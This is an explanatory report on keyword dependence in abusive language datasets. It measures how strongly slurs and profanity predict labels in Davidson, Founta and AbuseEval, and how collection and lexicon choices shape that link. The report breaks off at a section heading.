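# Keyword dependence in abusive language datasets: how strongly slurs and profanity predict labels, and how this inflates detector scores

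## What is an abusive language dataset, and what counts as a keyword?

Abusive language detection is the use of software to find insults, threats, hate speech and similar material in online posts. It is a branch of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Social media platforms carry far more posts than human moderators can read, so they use this software to remove posts or queue them for review. Battistelli, Benamara and Patti (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue of the TAL Journal on Abusive Language*, use "abusive language" as an umbrella term for everything from toxic remarks to hate speech and stereotypes. They also describe how detectors can wrongly remove harmless posts (over-moderation) or leave harmful ones up (under-moderation).

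Slurs and swear words have a lot to do with both failures. Many abusive posts contain them, so a program can catch much of the abuse by looking for those words. But friends swear at each other, people reclaim slurs once used against them, and many cruel posts contain no bad language. How much a detector relies on the words depends largely on its dataset, the examples it learned from.

### Building a dataset and scoring a detector

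An abusive language dataset is a collection of posts, often from Twitter, each with a label such as "offensive" or "normal". *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts abuse at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the type. A random sample would therefore contain very little abuse, so most teams search for posts that are likely to be abusive. Several people, usually paid crowd workers, then read each post and choose a label, and the post gets the label that the majority chose.

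The last step is to split the collection into a training set, which the detector learns from, and a test set, which it does not see until training is over. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which has 13,240 tweets for training and 860 for testing.

The detector is a classifier, a program that assigns labels to posts. During training, it adjusts its internal numbers so that its predictions match the labels of the training posts as closely as possible. The simplest classifier that Zampieri and colleagues tried, a linear support vector machine, learns one weight per word and labels a tweet based on the sum of its words' weights. Words typical of offensive tweets raise the sum, and words typical of other tweets lower it. Neural networks can also use word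 order and context, but they still learn whatever patterns in the training posts predict the label.

Suppose a test set holds 100 posts, 20 of them offensive and 80 harmless. A detector flags 25 posts, of which 15 are offensive and 10 are harmless.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are offensive | 15/25 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of offensive posts that the detector flags | 15/20 = 0.75 |
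| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × P × R / (P + R) | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1 | F1 for each class, averaged with equal weight | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless posts that the detector flags | 10/80 = 12.5% |

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. A detector that flags all 100 posts has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.20 and its F1 only 0.33. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes. The earlier detector left 75 posts unflagged, and 70 of them were harmless, so its precision on the harmless class is 0.93, its recall 0.875 and its F1 0.90. Averaging that with its F1 of 0.67 on the abusive class gives a macro-F1 of about 0.78.

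Equal weighting matters because the classes differ in size. On OLID's test set, a program that labels every tweet "not offensive" is right 72% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.42. A high overall score can also hide poor results on the most important class. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for its best classifier, but on hate speech, the smallest of the three classes, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61.

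### Offensive language, abuse and hate speech

Offensive language is language that is rude or unacceptable, whether or not it attacks anyone. Abuse is language meant to attack a person or a group. Hate speech is abuse aimed at a group identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. For example, swearing at a broken printer is only offensive, but swearing at the technician is also abuse.

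The line between offensive and abusive language is hard to apply to a single tweet. In *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) compared published definitions and found that those of offensive language stress the wording and the receiver's reaction, while those of abuse stress the speaker's intent. An annotator can see the wording, but judging intent often requires a conversation that the annotator never sees. Caselli and colleagues marked the tweet "I miss you b*tch!!" as not abusive because they couldn't tell from the text whether it was a threat or a greeting.

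Founta and colleagues ran trials to find out which labels crowd workers could tell apart. Workers could choose one or more of five labels for inappropriate posts, including "offensive" and "abusive". In the second trial, 88 tweets received at least 10 judgments each, and usually around 20. The votes for "offensive" and "abusive" were more alike than those for any other pair of labels, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same pattern of votes. The team merged these two labels and "aggressive" into one label, "abusive". Agreement then rose, with at least four of five workers choosing the same label for almost 70% of 300 trial tweets, though having fewer options also made the task easier.

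The wording of the definitions probably contributed to the problem. Both first mentioned strongly impolite or rude language and profanity. The definition of "offensive" also required a wish to insult a target, while "abusive" language might merely "show intense emotion". Caselli and colleagues use the two words in nearly the opposite way.

Davidson and colleagues told their workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful, but still found tweets that seemed to have been labeled without careful reading. One tweet labeled as hate speech said that curiosity is a b*tch, possibly because someone thought Curiosity was a person.

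Careful annotators can do somewhat better. Caselli and colleagues wrote their guidelines as a decision tree, and three of them labelled 100 tweets as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. It rose to 0.86 when they labelled the same tweets again after discussing their disagreements, so 0.61 is the better estimate of agreement between independent readers.

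### Three datasets: Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval

Researchers usually name a dataset after its first author. Three datasets often come up in work on keywords because their labels separate abuse from other offensive language, while most datasets have only yes-or-no labels.

**Davidson** consists of 24,783 tweets that crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. About 77% are labelled offensive but not hateful (own calculation from the published counts), whereas in most such datasets the majority of posts are harmless.

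**Founta** has 99,996 tweets labeled abusive, hateful, spam or normal. The 2018 paper describes 80,000 tweets, and the larger number comes from an updated release, *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020).

**AbuseEval** relabels OLID's 14,100 tweets. Caselli and colleagues marked which of the offensive tweets were abusive and whether the abuse was explicit. They judged that 1,713 of the 4,640 offensive tweets (37%, own calculation) were not abusive.

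Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, make the three datasets comparable by relabelling every tweet as abuse, offensive or normal. They count hate speech in Davidson and Founta as abuse. They count Founta's "abusive" tweets as offensive, because Founta's definition of that label doesn't require intent to attack, and they count Founta's spam as normal. The abuse class is therefore broader in AbuseEval, where it includes insults to individuals, than in Davidson and Founta, where it contains only hate speech.

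All three datasets are old for this field but still in use. OLID became widely used through a 2019 contest called OffensEval. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 800 teams registered for the contest and 115 submitted results. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) uses OLID, and *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) uses both Davidson and Founta.

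### Lexicons and keywords

In this report, a keyword is a slur or profanity on a fixed word list, called the lexicon. The oldest kind of detector searches a text for words in the lexicon and flags any matches, as *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) explains. Such a detector is easy to understand, but it ignores context and cannot find hate speech that contains no slur. Researchers also use lexicons to separate posts that contain a keyword from those that don't.

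Yin and Zubiaga combine two lists for this purpose. The first contains 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, a public database of terms that disparage groups by nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or class. Its operators retired it in 2022 and left the website up as an archive. The second contains 298 profanities from the No Swearing website, excluding those already in Hatebase. Kwon and Gruzd (2017) also used No Swearing, as a freely shared list of English swear words, in *Interpersonal Swearing Dictionary*.

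Hatebase's test for contributors shows the difference between a slur and a profanity. According to its *What qualifies as hate speech?*, a term should refer to a specific group, which rules out generalised insults, and it should be one that people can use with malicious intent. Many words that hardly anyone uses maliciously meet the second condition. Davidson and colleagues found harmless tweets in their collection that were included only because "bird" and "charlie" are Hatebase terms, and Ali and colleagues point to "India", which Hatebase lists as a slur. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) complain in *HALTT* that most such lists store words without separating their senses, so "snowflake" is the same entry in a weather report and in a political insult.

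Whether a post contains a keyword thus depends on which list is used. The six popular lexicons that Ali and colleagues compare range from 458 to 11,008 entries. After merging them and removing duplicates, foreign words and terms that depend heavily on context, they kept 749 entries.

### Labels and keywords combined

Each post has one of three labels and either contains a keyword or doesn't, so it falls into one of six cells. The cell names follow Yin and Zubiaga, except for the last cell, which they leave unnamed.

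| | Abuse | Offensive language | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keyword present** | *Explicit abuse:* "F*** liberals. Forever." | *Explicit offensive language:* "Worst experience of my f***ing life" | *Non-abusive keyword use:* "He's a damn good actor" |
| **Keyword absent** | *Implicit abuse:* "Your views on gun control stopped mattering in 1776." | *Implicit offensive language:* "That burrito is leaving my body at both ends" | *Plain normal post:* "He is so generous with his offers." |

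The burrito example is invented. The other five are real tweets, some shortened, that Zampieri, Caselli, Davidson and their colleagues published as examples. The cell for non-abusive keyword use covers different uses, including swearing for emphasis, slurs that a group has reclaimed, and "bird" when it means the animal.

The working definition of "implicit" used here differs from the linguistic one. Caselli and colleagues call abuse implicit when a reader has to infer it, for instance from sarcasm, irony or euphemism. They count a tweet that calls a man a sociopath as explicit, even if "sociopath" is not on any keyword list. Of the 2,927 abusive tweets in AbuseEval, Caselli's annotators judged 27% implicit, while 74% are implicit by Yin and Zubiaga's keyword test (own calculation from both sets of counts).

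Part of that gap arises because a fixed list finds only the words and spellings on it. Caselli and colleagues had earlier searched OLID's offensive tweets by hand for slurs and profanities, checking unfamiliar expressions in the online slang dictionary Urban Dictionary. They found at least one slur or profanity in 66% of the tweets, while the lexicons of Yin and Zubiaga match only 32% of the same tweets (own calculation).

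Yin and Zubiaga acknowledge this. They defend the keyword test because it is consistent across datasets and avoids a subjective judgement on every post, which seems a reasonable compromise for comparing datasets. But when a detector misses "implicit abuse" in their sense, the post may have been a blunt insult in words that no list contains.

### Keyword-intensive and keyword-dependent datasets

A dataset is keyword-intensive when a large share of its posts contain a keyword, whatever their label. It is keyword-dependent when keyword presence is strongly associated with the label, so that knowing whether a post contains a keyword helps considerably in predicting its label. The two properties do not always go together.

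In a hypothetical dataset of 100 posts, 95 contain a keyword and 57 of those are offensive, as are 3 of the 5 posts without one. The rate is 60% either way, so knowing whether a post contains a keyword doesn't help predict its label. In a second dataset of 100 posts, only 20 contain a keyword, but 18 of those are offensive, compared with 4 of the other 80. The second dataset is far less keyword-intensive but highly keyword-dependent. The Davidson and Founta datasets differ in roughly this way. Yin and Zubiaga found keywords in nearly every Davidson tweet and in about a third of Founta's, but keywords were much more strongly associated with labels in Founta.

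A detector trained on the second dataset might learn only to flag any post that contains a keyword. It would do very well on similar posts, with a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.82 and a false-positive rate under 3%. On the first dataset, it would flag 38 of the 40 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of 95%. The keyword is a shortcut, meaning a surface cue that predicts the label in one dataset but fails where people gathered or labelled the data differently. Testing on a different dataset (cross-dataset evaluation) can expose the shortcut, but testing on held-out posts from the training dataset (in-dataset evaluation) cannot, because those posts share the pattern that produced it.

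## How is the link between keywords and labels measured?

To measure the link, researchers search every post for words in a lexicon and compare how often each label occurs in posts with and without a keyword. Several standard statistics can summarise the difference, and they don't always rank datasets in the same order. The choice of lexicon also affects the result.

### The counts for AbuseEval, Davidson and Founta

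Yin and Zubiaga published the counts for three datasets, using their combined list of Hatebase slurs and No Swearing profanities.

| Dataset | Keyword | Abuse | Offensive | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | Present | 764 | 707 | 583 | 2,054 |
| | Absent | 2,163 | 1,006 | 8,877 | 12,046 |
| Davidson | Present | 1,408 | 19,163 | 3,992 | 24,563 |
| | Absent | 22 | 27 | 171 | 220 |
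| Founta | Present | 2,673 | 23,755 | 5,517 | 31,945 |
| | Absent | 2,292 | 3,395 | 62,364 | 68,051 |

The figure of 19,163 for Davidson is the dataset's 19,190 offensive tweets minus the 27 without a keyword (own calculation).

Keyword intensity, the share of posts with a keyword, is 14.6% in AbuseEval, 31.9% in Founta and 99.1% in Davidson (own calculation). All three are probably higher than on Twitter as a whole. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Do You Really Want to Hurt Me?*, cite an earlier study in which 7.73% of randomly sampled tweets contained a swear word, although that study used a different word list.

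The table uses Yin and Zubiaga's mapping, which counts Founta's "abusive" tweets as offensive language and its spam as normal. Counting abusive tweets as offensive does not affect a measure that merges abuse and offensive language, but counting spam as normal can. Ali and colleagues discarded Founta's spam and had 53,851 normal tweets left, so about 14,000 of the 67,881 normal tweets in the table must be spam (own calculation). If spam rarely contains slurs or swear words, including it makes the link look stronger by adding thousands of tweets that are labelled normal and contain no keywords.

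### Chi-squared and Cramér's V

Yin and Zubiaga tested the link with chi-squared, a statistic that compares the actual counts with the counts expected if keywords and labels were unrelated. In AbuseEval, 14.6% of all tweets contain a keyword. If keywords were unrelated to labels, the same share of the 9,460 normal tweets would contain one, or about 1,378, but only 583 do.

The formula is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

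where O is the actual count in a cell, E is the expected count (row total × column total / number of posts), and Σ means adding up the results for all six cells. The cell for normal tweets with a keyword contributes (583 − 1,378)² / 1,378, or about 459. Adding the other five cells gives 1,831, the value that Yin and Zubiaga report for AbuseEval. Their values for the other datasets are 619 for Davidson and 57,343 for Founta. They conclude that Founta is the most keyword-dependent of the three, followed by AbuseEval and then Davidson.

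Chi-squared is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes, because it grows with the number of posts. Combining three copies of Davidson would leave every proportion the same but triple chi-squared to about 1,857, above AbuseEval's. The p-values also depend on dataset size. All three are below 0.001, which only shows that some link exists, and in a dataset as large as Founta even a negligible link would give a p-value that low.

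Cramér's V corrects for size:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

Here n is the number of posts and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. The tables have two rows and three columns, so k − 1 is 1 and V is the square root of χ²/n. V is 0.36 for AbuseEval, 0.16 for Davidson and 0.76 for Founta (own calculation). Yin and Zubiaga's ranking therefore stays the same after correcting for dataset size.

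### Why Davidson's rank depends on the measure

Davidson ranks second on other measures. To calculate them, it helps to merge abuse and offensive language into one class and compare it with normal posts.

| Own calculations from the counts above | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or offensive, among posts with a keyword | 72% | 84% | 83% |
| Abusive or offensive, among posts without a keyword | 26% | 22% | 8% |
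| Difference in percentage points | 45 | 61 | 74 |
| Odds ratio | 7 | 18 | 53 |
| Cramér's V, with three labels | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

The odds ratio divides the odds that a text with a keyword is labeled abusive or offensive by the same odds for a text without one. A ratio of 1 means there is no link. Among Davidson tweets with a keyword, 20,571 are abusive or offensive and 3,992 are normal, which gives odds of 5.2 to 1. Among those without a keyword, 49 are abusive or offensive and 171 are normal, or 0.29 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 18.

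Davidson's V is low mainly because only 220 of its 24,783 tweets lack a keyword. V reflects how much keyword presence helps predict labels across the whole dataset. Always guessing "abusive or offensive" would be right for 20,620 tweets, and switching the guess to "normal" for the 220 without a keyword would get only another 122 right.

Randomly deleting Founta's keyword-free tweets until 99.1% of the remaining tweets contained a keyword, as in Davidson, would lower V on the merged labels from 0.74 to about 0.18 (own calculation). The odds ratio would still be 53, because the labels of tweets with and without keywords would differ just as much. Davidson's V on the merged labels is 0.15, so most of the gap in V between the two datasets comes from the difference in the share of tweets that contain a keyword.

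Comparing V with its maximum possible value in each dataset gives another measure of keyword dependence. Davidson's V on the merged labels would be only 0.21 even if all 220 of its keyword-free tweets were normal. Its actual V is 73% of that maximum, compared with 75% for Founta and 58% for AbuseEval (own calculation). By this measure, Davidson is nearly as keyword-dependent as Founta.

That result doesn't deserve much weight either, because the 220 tweets are certainly not a random sample of tweets without keywords. Davidson and colleagues drew their sample from tweets containing Hatebase terms, so every tweet should contain a keyword. The 220 exceptions may exist only because Yin and Zubiaga used a different copy of Hatebase or matched words differently. The odds ratio is also sensitive to small changes in this group. If a slightly different search found keywords in 25 of its 49 abusive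 or offensive tweets, the odds ratio would double to about 37 (own calculation).

Davidson largely lacks the comparison group needed to measure the link between keywords and labels. It does contain many harmless tweets with keywords. Of its normal tweets, 96% contain a keyword, compared with 8% in Founta and 6% in AbuseEval (own calculation).

### Abuse and offensive language separately

Merging the two classes makes the measures easier to calculate but hides a large difference between the classes. The odds ratios below compare each class with normal posts.

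| Own calculations from the counts above | AbuseEval | Davidson | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language compared with normal posts | 11 | 30 | 79 |
| Abuse compared with normal posts | 5 | 3 | 13 |

In every dataset, keywords separate normal posts from offensive language much better than from abuse. In Davidson's dataset, hate speech is even slightly more common among tweets without a keyword (10%) than among tweets with one (6%), although the first figure is based on just 22 tweets.

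A separate test by Caselli and colleagues gives a similar result. They took the 861 highest-scoring words from a dictionary of abusive words scored for offensiveness, and searched OLID's 860 test tweets for them. The link between these words and OLID's original offensive label has a V of 0.45 and an odds ratio of 9. For AbuseEval's abuse label, V is 0.32 and the odds ratio is 5 (own calculation from their published precision and recall). The tweets and the word list are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the labels.

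The definition of a dataset's labels therefore affects its keyword dependence. A dataset that puts all rude language in its positive class will tend to look more keyword-dependent than one that labels only attacks, even if both contain the same posts.

### Which measure to report

Publishing the full table of counts, as Yin and Zubiaga did, is most useful because readers can calculate every other measure from it. A summary needs separate figures for intensity and dependence. Intensity shows how many examples of each kind a detector has to learn from.

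The two shares (72% and 26% for AbuseEval) are the easiest measure of dependence to understand and probably the best to lead with. Their serious drawback is that they depend on how common abuse is in the dataset, so they aren't reliable estimates for real posts. In Founta, 82% of abusive or offensive tweets contain a keyword, and so do 8% of normal tweets. If those rates held on Twitter as a whole and 3% of all tweets were abusive or offensive, only 24% of tweets with a keyword would be abusive or offensive, compared with 83% in the dataset (own calculation). The 3% is the top of the range that Founta and colleagues give for individual types of abuse.

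The odds ratio avoids this problem because it stays the same if a team collects extra abusive posts, or extra posts with keywords, as long as the team picks them at random within those groups. It is therefore better for comparing datasets collected in different ways. However, Founta's team selected an eighth of its tweets for having both an offensive word and strongly negative sentiment, and selecting on both at once can change the ratio.

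An odds ratio also needs a confidence interval, particularly when one cell is small. The 95% intervals are about 6.4 to 7.8 for AbuseEval, 13 to 25 for Davidson and 50 to 55 for Founta (own calculation). These intervals cover only chance variation, and changing the word list or the labels can move the ratio outside them. For example, if none of Founta's spam contained a keyword, removing the spam would lower the dataset's odds ratio from 53 to 41, which would still be by far the highest of the three.

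Cramér's V indicates how much a detector could gain within one dataset by using keyword presence. If V is low, a detector that learned only to look for keywords would gain little on that dataset, but posts with and without keywords may still be labeled abusive at different rates. A more direct way to measure the gain is to score a rule that flags every post with a keyword.

There is little reason to report chi-squared on its own. Identifying which keywords are responsible for the link requires statistics for individual words, which none of these measures provides.

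### How much the lexicon changes the result

OLID is useful for studying the effect of the lexicon because several teams have searched its tweets with different word lists. Pamungkas and colleagues used only the No Swearing list. Caselli and colleagues used their 861-word dictionary and also reported results for Duluth, an OffensEval contest entry that flagged any tweet containing one of 563 words.

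| Word list | Tweets searched | Contain a keyword | Offensive, with keyword | Offensive, without | Odds ratio | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Swearing (349 words, minus two) | 13,240 (training) | 10% | 84% | 28% | 14 | 0.36 |
| Hatebase and No Swearing (1,830 words) | 14,100 (all) | 15% | 72% | 26% | 7 | 0.34 |
| Caselli's dictionary (861 words) | 860 (test) | 25% | 63% | 16% | 9 | 0.45 |
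| Duluth (563 words) | 860 (test) | 22% | 67% | 17% | 10 | 0.47 |

The percentages, odds ratios and V values were calculated for this report from published counts or scores, and "offensive" here means OLID's original label. Results for lists checked only against the test set are hard to compare precisely with the others because 860 tweets is a small sample. Still, the odds ratio for No Swearing alone is twice that for the combined list, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

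The longest list has 1,830 entries and matches 15% of tweets, while Duluth's 563 words match 22%. This is partly because Duluth's list included words that appeared at least five times in OLID's offensive training tweets. A list made this way suits the dataset, but it partly builds in the link between keywords and labels that it is supposed to measure. A list compiled without looking at the labels is safer for an audit.

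### Ordinary words in the lexicon

When a lexicon includes many everyday words, such as "bird" and "India" in Hatebase, harmless posts are counted as containing keywords, which weakens the measured link between keywords and abusive labels.

There seems to be no published count of how many Hatebase matches are ordinary words, but some of the figures above give an idea. No Swearing alone matched 1,320 OLID tweets, of which 16% were not offensive. The combined list matched 734 more, of which 51% were not offensive (own calculation). The comparison is rough because Yin and Zubiaga also searched the test tweets, which Pamungkas and colleagues left out. Some of the extra matches must also be real slurs used harmlessly. But Hatebase's entries predict the label much less reliably than ordinary swear words do.

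The Davidson dataset may have the same problem. Yin and Zubiaga sorted its keywords by the kind of group they refer to and found that slurs about nationality and class were most common in normal tweets. This suggests that many of the matches may be everyday words rather than slurs.

Hatebase did only slightly better on posts from a white supremacist forum. According to *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), 9.28% of the vocabulary in hateful text was in Hatebase, compared with 6.57% of the vocabulary in the other text. These percentages count each distinct word once, so they don't show what share of posts contain a Hatebase term, but they suggest that a Hatebase match alone is weak evidence of hate.

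The simplest remedy is to remove the ambiguous words. Pamungkas and colleagues took out "ho", which in these tweets was mostly short for "how", and "hard on", which turned up in phrases like "working hard on this task". Davidson and colleagues recommend a small lexicon with high precision over a large one with high recall, and released a shortened version of Hatebase. Ali and colleagues cleaned their list partly because they planned to expand it automatically with words used in similar ways. With "India" on the list, the program would have added other countries.

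Another option is to weight words by how offensive they are, so that a mildly offensive word counts less than an obvious slur. Caselli and colleagues calculated an "offensive prior" for each tweet, which is the average offensiveness score of all the dictionary words in it. In OLID's training set, the mean prior was 0.25 for offensive tweets and 0.06 for the others. The drawback is that the result depends on the scores as well as on the choice of words.

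Even a perfect list of slurs and swear words would only show that the words are present, not whether they are used abusively. Pamungkas and colleagues labelled 1,511 uses of swear words in OLID and judged that 891 were not abusive. Most of those 891 were in tweets that OLID labels offensive, such as "I was definitely drunk as sh*t". Keywords can therefore strongly predict the offensive label even if most swearing is harmless.

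### Missing words and disguised spellings

A lexicon can also miss keywords, and then abusive posts end up in the group without them. This usually weakens the measured link too.

AbuseEval shows how large the effect might be. Caselli's hand search found keywords in about twice as many of OLID's offensive tweets as the combined list did (3,055 against 1,471). His search did not cover the non-offensive tweets, so the full table is unknown. If the number of non-offensive tweets with a keyword rose in the same proportion, from 583 to about 1,211, V on the merged labels would rise from 0.34 to 0.54 and the odds ratio from 7 to 13 (own calculation).

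The true figures could be lower than that, because Caselli and colleagues counted an abbreviation as explicit if any of its Urban Dictionary meanings was offensive. A rule that broad might also find many keywords in normal tweets. But about 2,850 normal tweets (30%) would have to contain a keyword before V fell back to 0.34 (own calculation). That seems unlikely, so the published counts probably understate how keyword-dependent AbuseEval is.

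Keyword lists miss some words because they are new and others because people deliberately disguise them. Ali and colleagues give examples of people leaving out letters, adding punctuation as in "nas.ty", or writing "ducking" for a similar swear word. To find such terms, they started with 749 known words and used language models to represent each word in their tweets as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. They then checked the words closest to the known ones by hand and rejected 36%. Their longest updated list had 1,433 words.

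They then trained simple classifiers on Founta with the original and updated lists as features. With the original list, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) found 74% of the hateful or abusive tweets, and with the longest list it found 93%. Precision also improved, from 0.74 to 0.86. These scores measure classifier performance and don't translate directly into V or an odds ratio, but they show that the shorter list missed much of the link between words and labels in Founta. The improvement might be smaller on other data, because the new words came from tweets the team was studying.

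Adding words to a lexicon can bring back the problem of ambiguity. Ali and colleagues describe a 2016 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan replaced slurs with the names of technology companies such as Google and Skype. No fixed list of words can catch those posts without also matching a huge number of harmless ones, because it would have to include words like "Google".

### Words whose meaning changes

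Changes in meaning over time cause a similar problem, because a word can become an insult while keeping its older meaning. The three datasets consist of tweets from the 2010s, and a lexicon from 2026 may include words that were harmless then. Conversely, an old lexicon can miss newer insults in recent posts. Hatebase has been retired, so it will fall further behind. Its operators have also deprecated the interface that let programs download its terms, so anyone repeating Yin and Zubiaga's measurement needs a saved copy. Saved copies may differ. Yin and Zubiaga used 1,532 Hatebase slurs, while Ali and colleagues list 1,565 entries.

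Franzese and colleagues are working on a lexicon that takes time into account. They combined nine existing lists, including Hatebase, into 21,263 entries. After removing plurals, very short words and anything without a structured entry in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, they had 6,696 words. At least 2,503 of these, or 37% (own calculation), had both a derogatory and a neutral sense. The true number is probably higher because this count excludes words that were very rare, very common or had more than 30 definitions. Many words in these lists are therefore ambiguous, and deleting a few obvious cases like "India" won't remove the ambiguity.

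The next steps were much more selective. A language model, given each word's definitions but not the word itself, checked whether at least one was offensive and at least one was not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 then judged the remaining words twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words labelled hateful in only one of the two roles went on to a final check by hand. This left 19 words with separate definitions for each sense, including "snowflake", "karen" and "swine".

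Nineteen words are far too few for measuring keyword dependence, and the selection was not very stable. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. All 19 words also changed in the same direction, from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since old newspapers rarely printed slurs, and point out that slurs can lose their force when the people they target reclaim them. The format may be the more useful contribution for now, because a lexicon that separates senses would let a researcher count "snowflake" only where it is an insult, although a person or program would still have to decide which sense each post uses.

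*Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a similar but larger effort, with vocabularies in English, French and Greek. Its team collected derogatory terms from Wiktionary and had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 remove those without a real derogatory use and describe the rest. Human evaluators agreed with more than 90% of the model's filtering decisions. The team also found that Wiktionary is sometimes slow to record changes, especially when a community has reclaimed a slur. Filtering the list with a language model does little to correct for outdated entries.

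Researchers can also study the influence of words without a list of slurs. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) did this for posts about stress and mental health, training classifiers on word fragments and features of writing style, and comparing datasets labelled by people with datasets labelled automatically. Adding word fragments to the style features lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 on the human labels but raised it by 0.02 on the automatic ones, which suggests that the automatic labels depend more on particular words. The two kinds of features are not fully separate, because 110 of the 154 style features are based on word categories. A similar comparison for abuse could reveal links between labels and words that no lexicon contains, but measuring how much of the effect comes from slurs and profanity would still require a word list.

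## How do collection and annotation create the link?

Yin and Zubiaga argue that the choice of which posts to label mainly determines how keyword-intensive a dataset is, and that the labelling determines how keyword-dependent it is. They infer this from AbuseEval, Davidson and Founta, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate any one cause. Their claim about intensity holds up well, but their claim about dependence is only partly right. Founta's way of choosing tweets probably also strengthened the link between keywords and labels, and offensive language would contain many keywords however people collected and labelled it.

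### Why most teams don't label random posts

If only 0.1% of tweets contain some type of abuse, a team has to label a million random tweets to find 1,000 examples. Founta and colleagues initially paid workers five cents for every ten tweets and collected five judgments per tweet. At that rate, labeling a million tweets would cost $25,000 (own calculation), nearly all of it spent on harmless tweets.

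Random sampling is still possible with enough annotators. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a project in which 36 people labelled more than 300,000 tweets, including random samples. Because annotators can easily lose concentration when almost everything is harmless, the team hid four known positive examples in every batch of 2,500 tweets. An annotator who missed them had to redo the batch.

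Most teams use cheaper methods, two of which Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) distinguish in *Detection of Abusive Language*. In biased sampling, a team searches for words or topics that tend to come with abuse and labels only what the search finds. In boosted random sampling, it draws posts at random and then adds others that are likely to be abusive. This keeps many ordinary posts for comparison, while a biased sample may contain hardly any.

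### How Davidson, Founta and OLID chose their tweets

Davidson and colleagues used biased sampling and applied the Hatebase list twice. They searched Twitter for its terms, found 33,458 users who had tweeted them, and downloaded those users' timelines, which contained 85.4 million tweets. They then drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those with a Hatebase term. The timelines included everyday tweets, but this second filter removed any that lacked a listed term.

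Founta's team used boosted random sampling. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over 11 days in 2017 and removed spam, retweets and tweets in other languages. They then drew 70,000 tweets at random and added 10,000 that contained a word from Hatebase or No Swearing and were rated strongly negative by automatic sentiment scoring. When they compared 10,000 of the random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones, almost half of the judgments were "abusive" or "hateful", and nearly all of those were for boosted tweets.

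The later release of 99,996 tweets, which Yin and Zubiaga used, probably contains many more boosted tweets. In the original project, about 18.5% of judgments were "abusive" or "hateful". If the final labels followed the same proportions, about 14,800 of the 80,000 tweets had one of these labels. The release has 32,115 such tweets, so about 17,300 of the roughly 20,000 added tweets must have been labelled abusive or hateful (own calculation). A random sample would hardly contain that many, and Founta and colleagues had said they planned to add more boosted data. On this rough estimate, almost 30,000 tweets in the release are boosted. Each should contain a listed word, so they may account for most of the 31,945 tweets in which Yin and Zubiaga found a keyword.

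Zampieri and colleagues built OLID through biased sampling with mostly harmless search phrases. They tested nine searches on 300 tweets, dropped three that found little offensive language, including "they are", and added four political terms. In the full dataset, only Twitter's own filter for unsafe content returned mostly offensive tweets, at 59%. For the other searches, the offensive share ranged from 21% for "you are" to 38% for "liberals", with "gun control" at 35%.

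The share of tweets with a keyword follows from these choices. It is 99% in Davidson, 32% in Founta and 15% in OLID.

But biased sampling doesn't always produce more keywords. Wiegand and his co-authors compared six datasets using a lexicon of abusive words. In the three with biased samples, 33% to 51% of abusive posts contained a listed word, compared with 65% to 77% in the three with boosted random samples. The biased samples came largely from searches for topics that attract abuse, which can return stereotypes and sarcasm as well as slurs. So the share of abusive posts that contain keywords depends more on what the team searched for than on which of the two sampling methods it used.

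### How sampling can strengthen the link

Searching for slurs alone raises the share of posts that contain them but doesn't change the odds ratio between slurs and abuse labels. Founta et al. also required posts in their boosted sample to have negative sentiment, which favours posts that annotators will consider abusive.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 random posts, 100 contain a keyword. Half of those 100 are offensive, as are 90 of the other 900, so the odds ratio is 9. Adding another 100 random posts with keywords would bring in about 50 offensive and 50 harmless ones, and the ratio would still be 9. But if the extra posts are also selected for strongly negative sentiment, perhaps 90 of them will be offensive. The ratio then rises to 21, even though annotators label posts the same way as before.

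Part of Founta's high keyword dependence therefore probably comes from sampling. Measuring the link in its randomly sampled tweets alone would show how much.

### Two sampling methods on the same collection of posts

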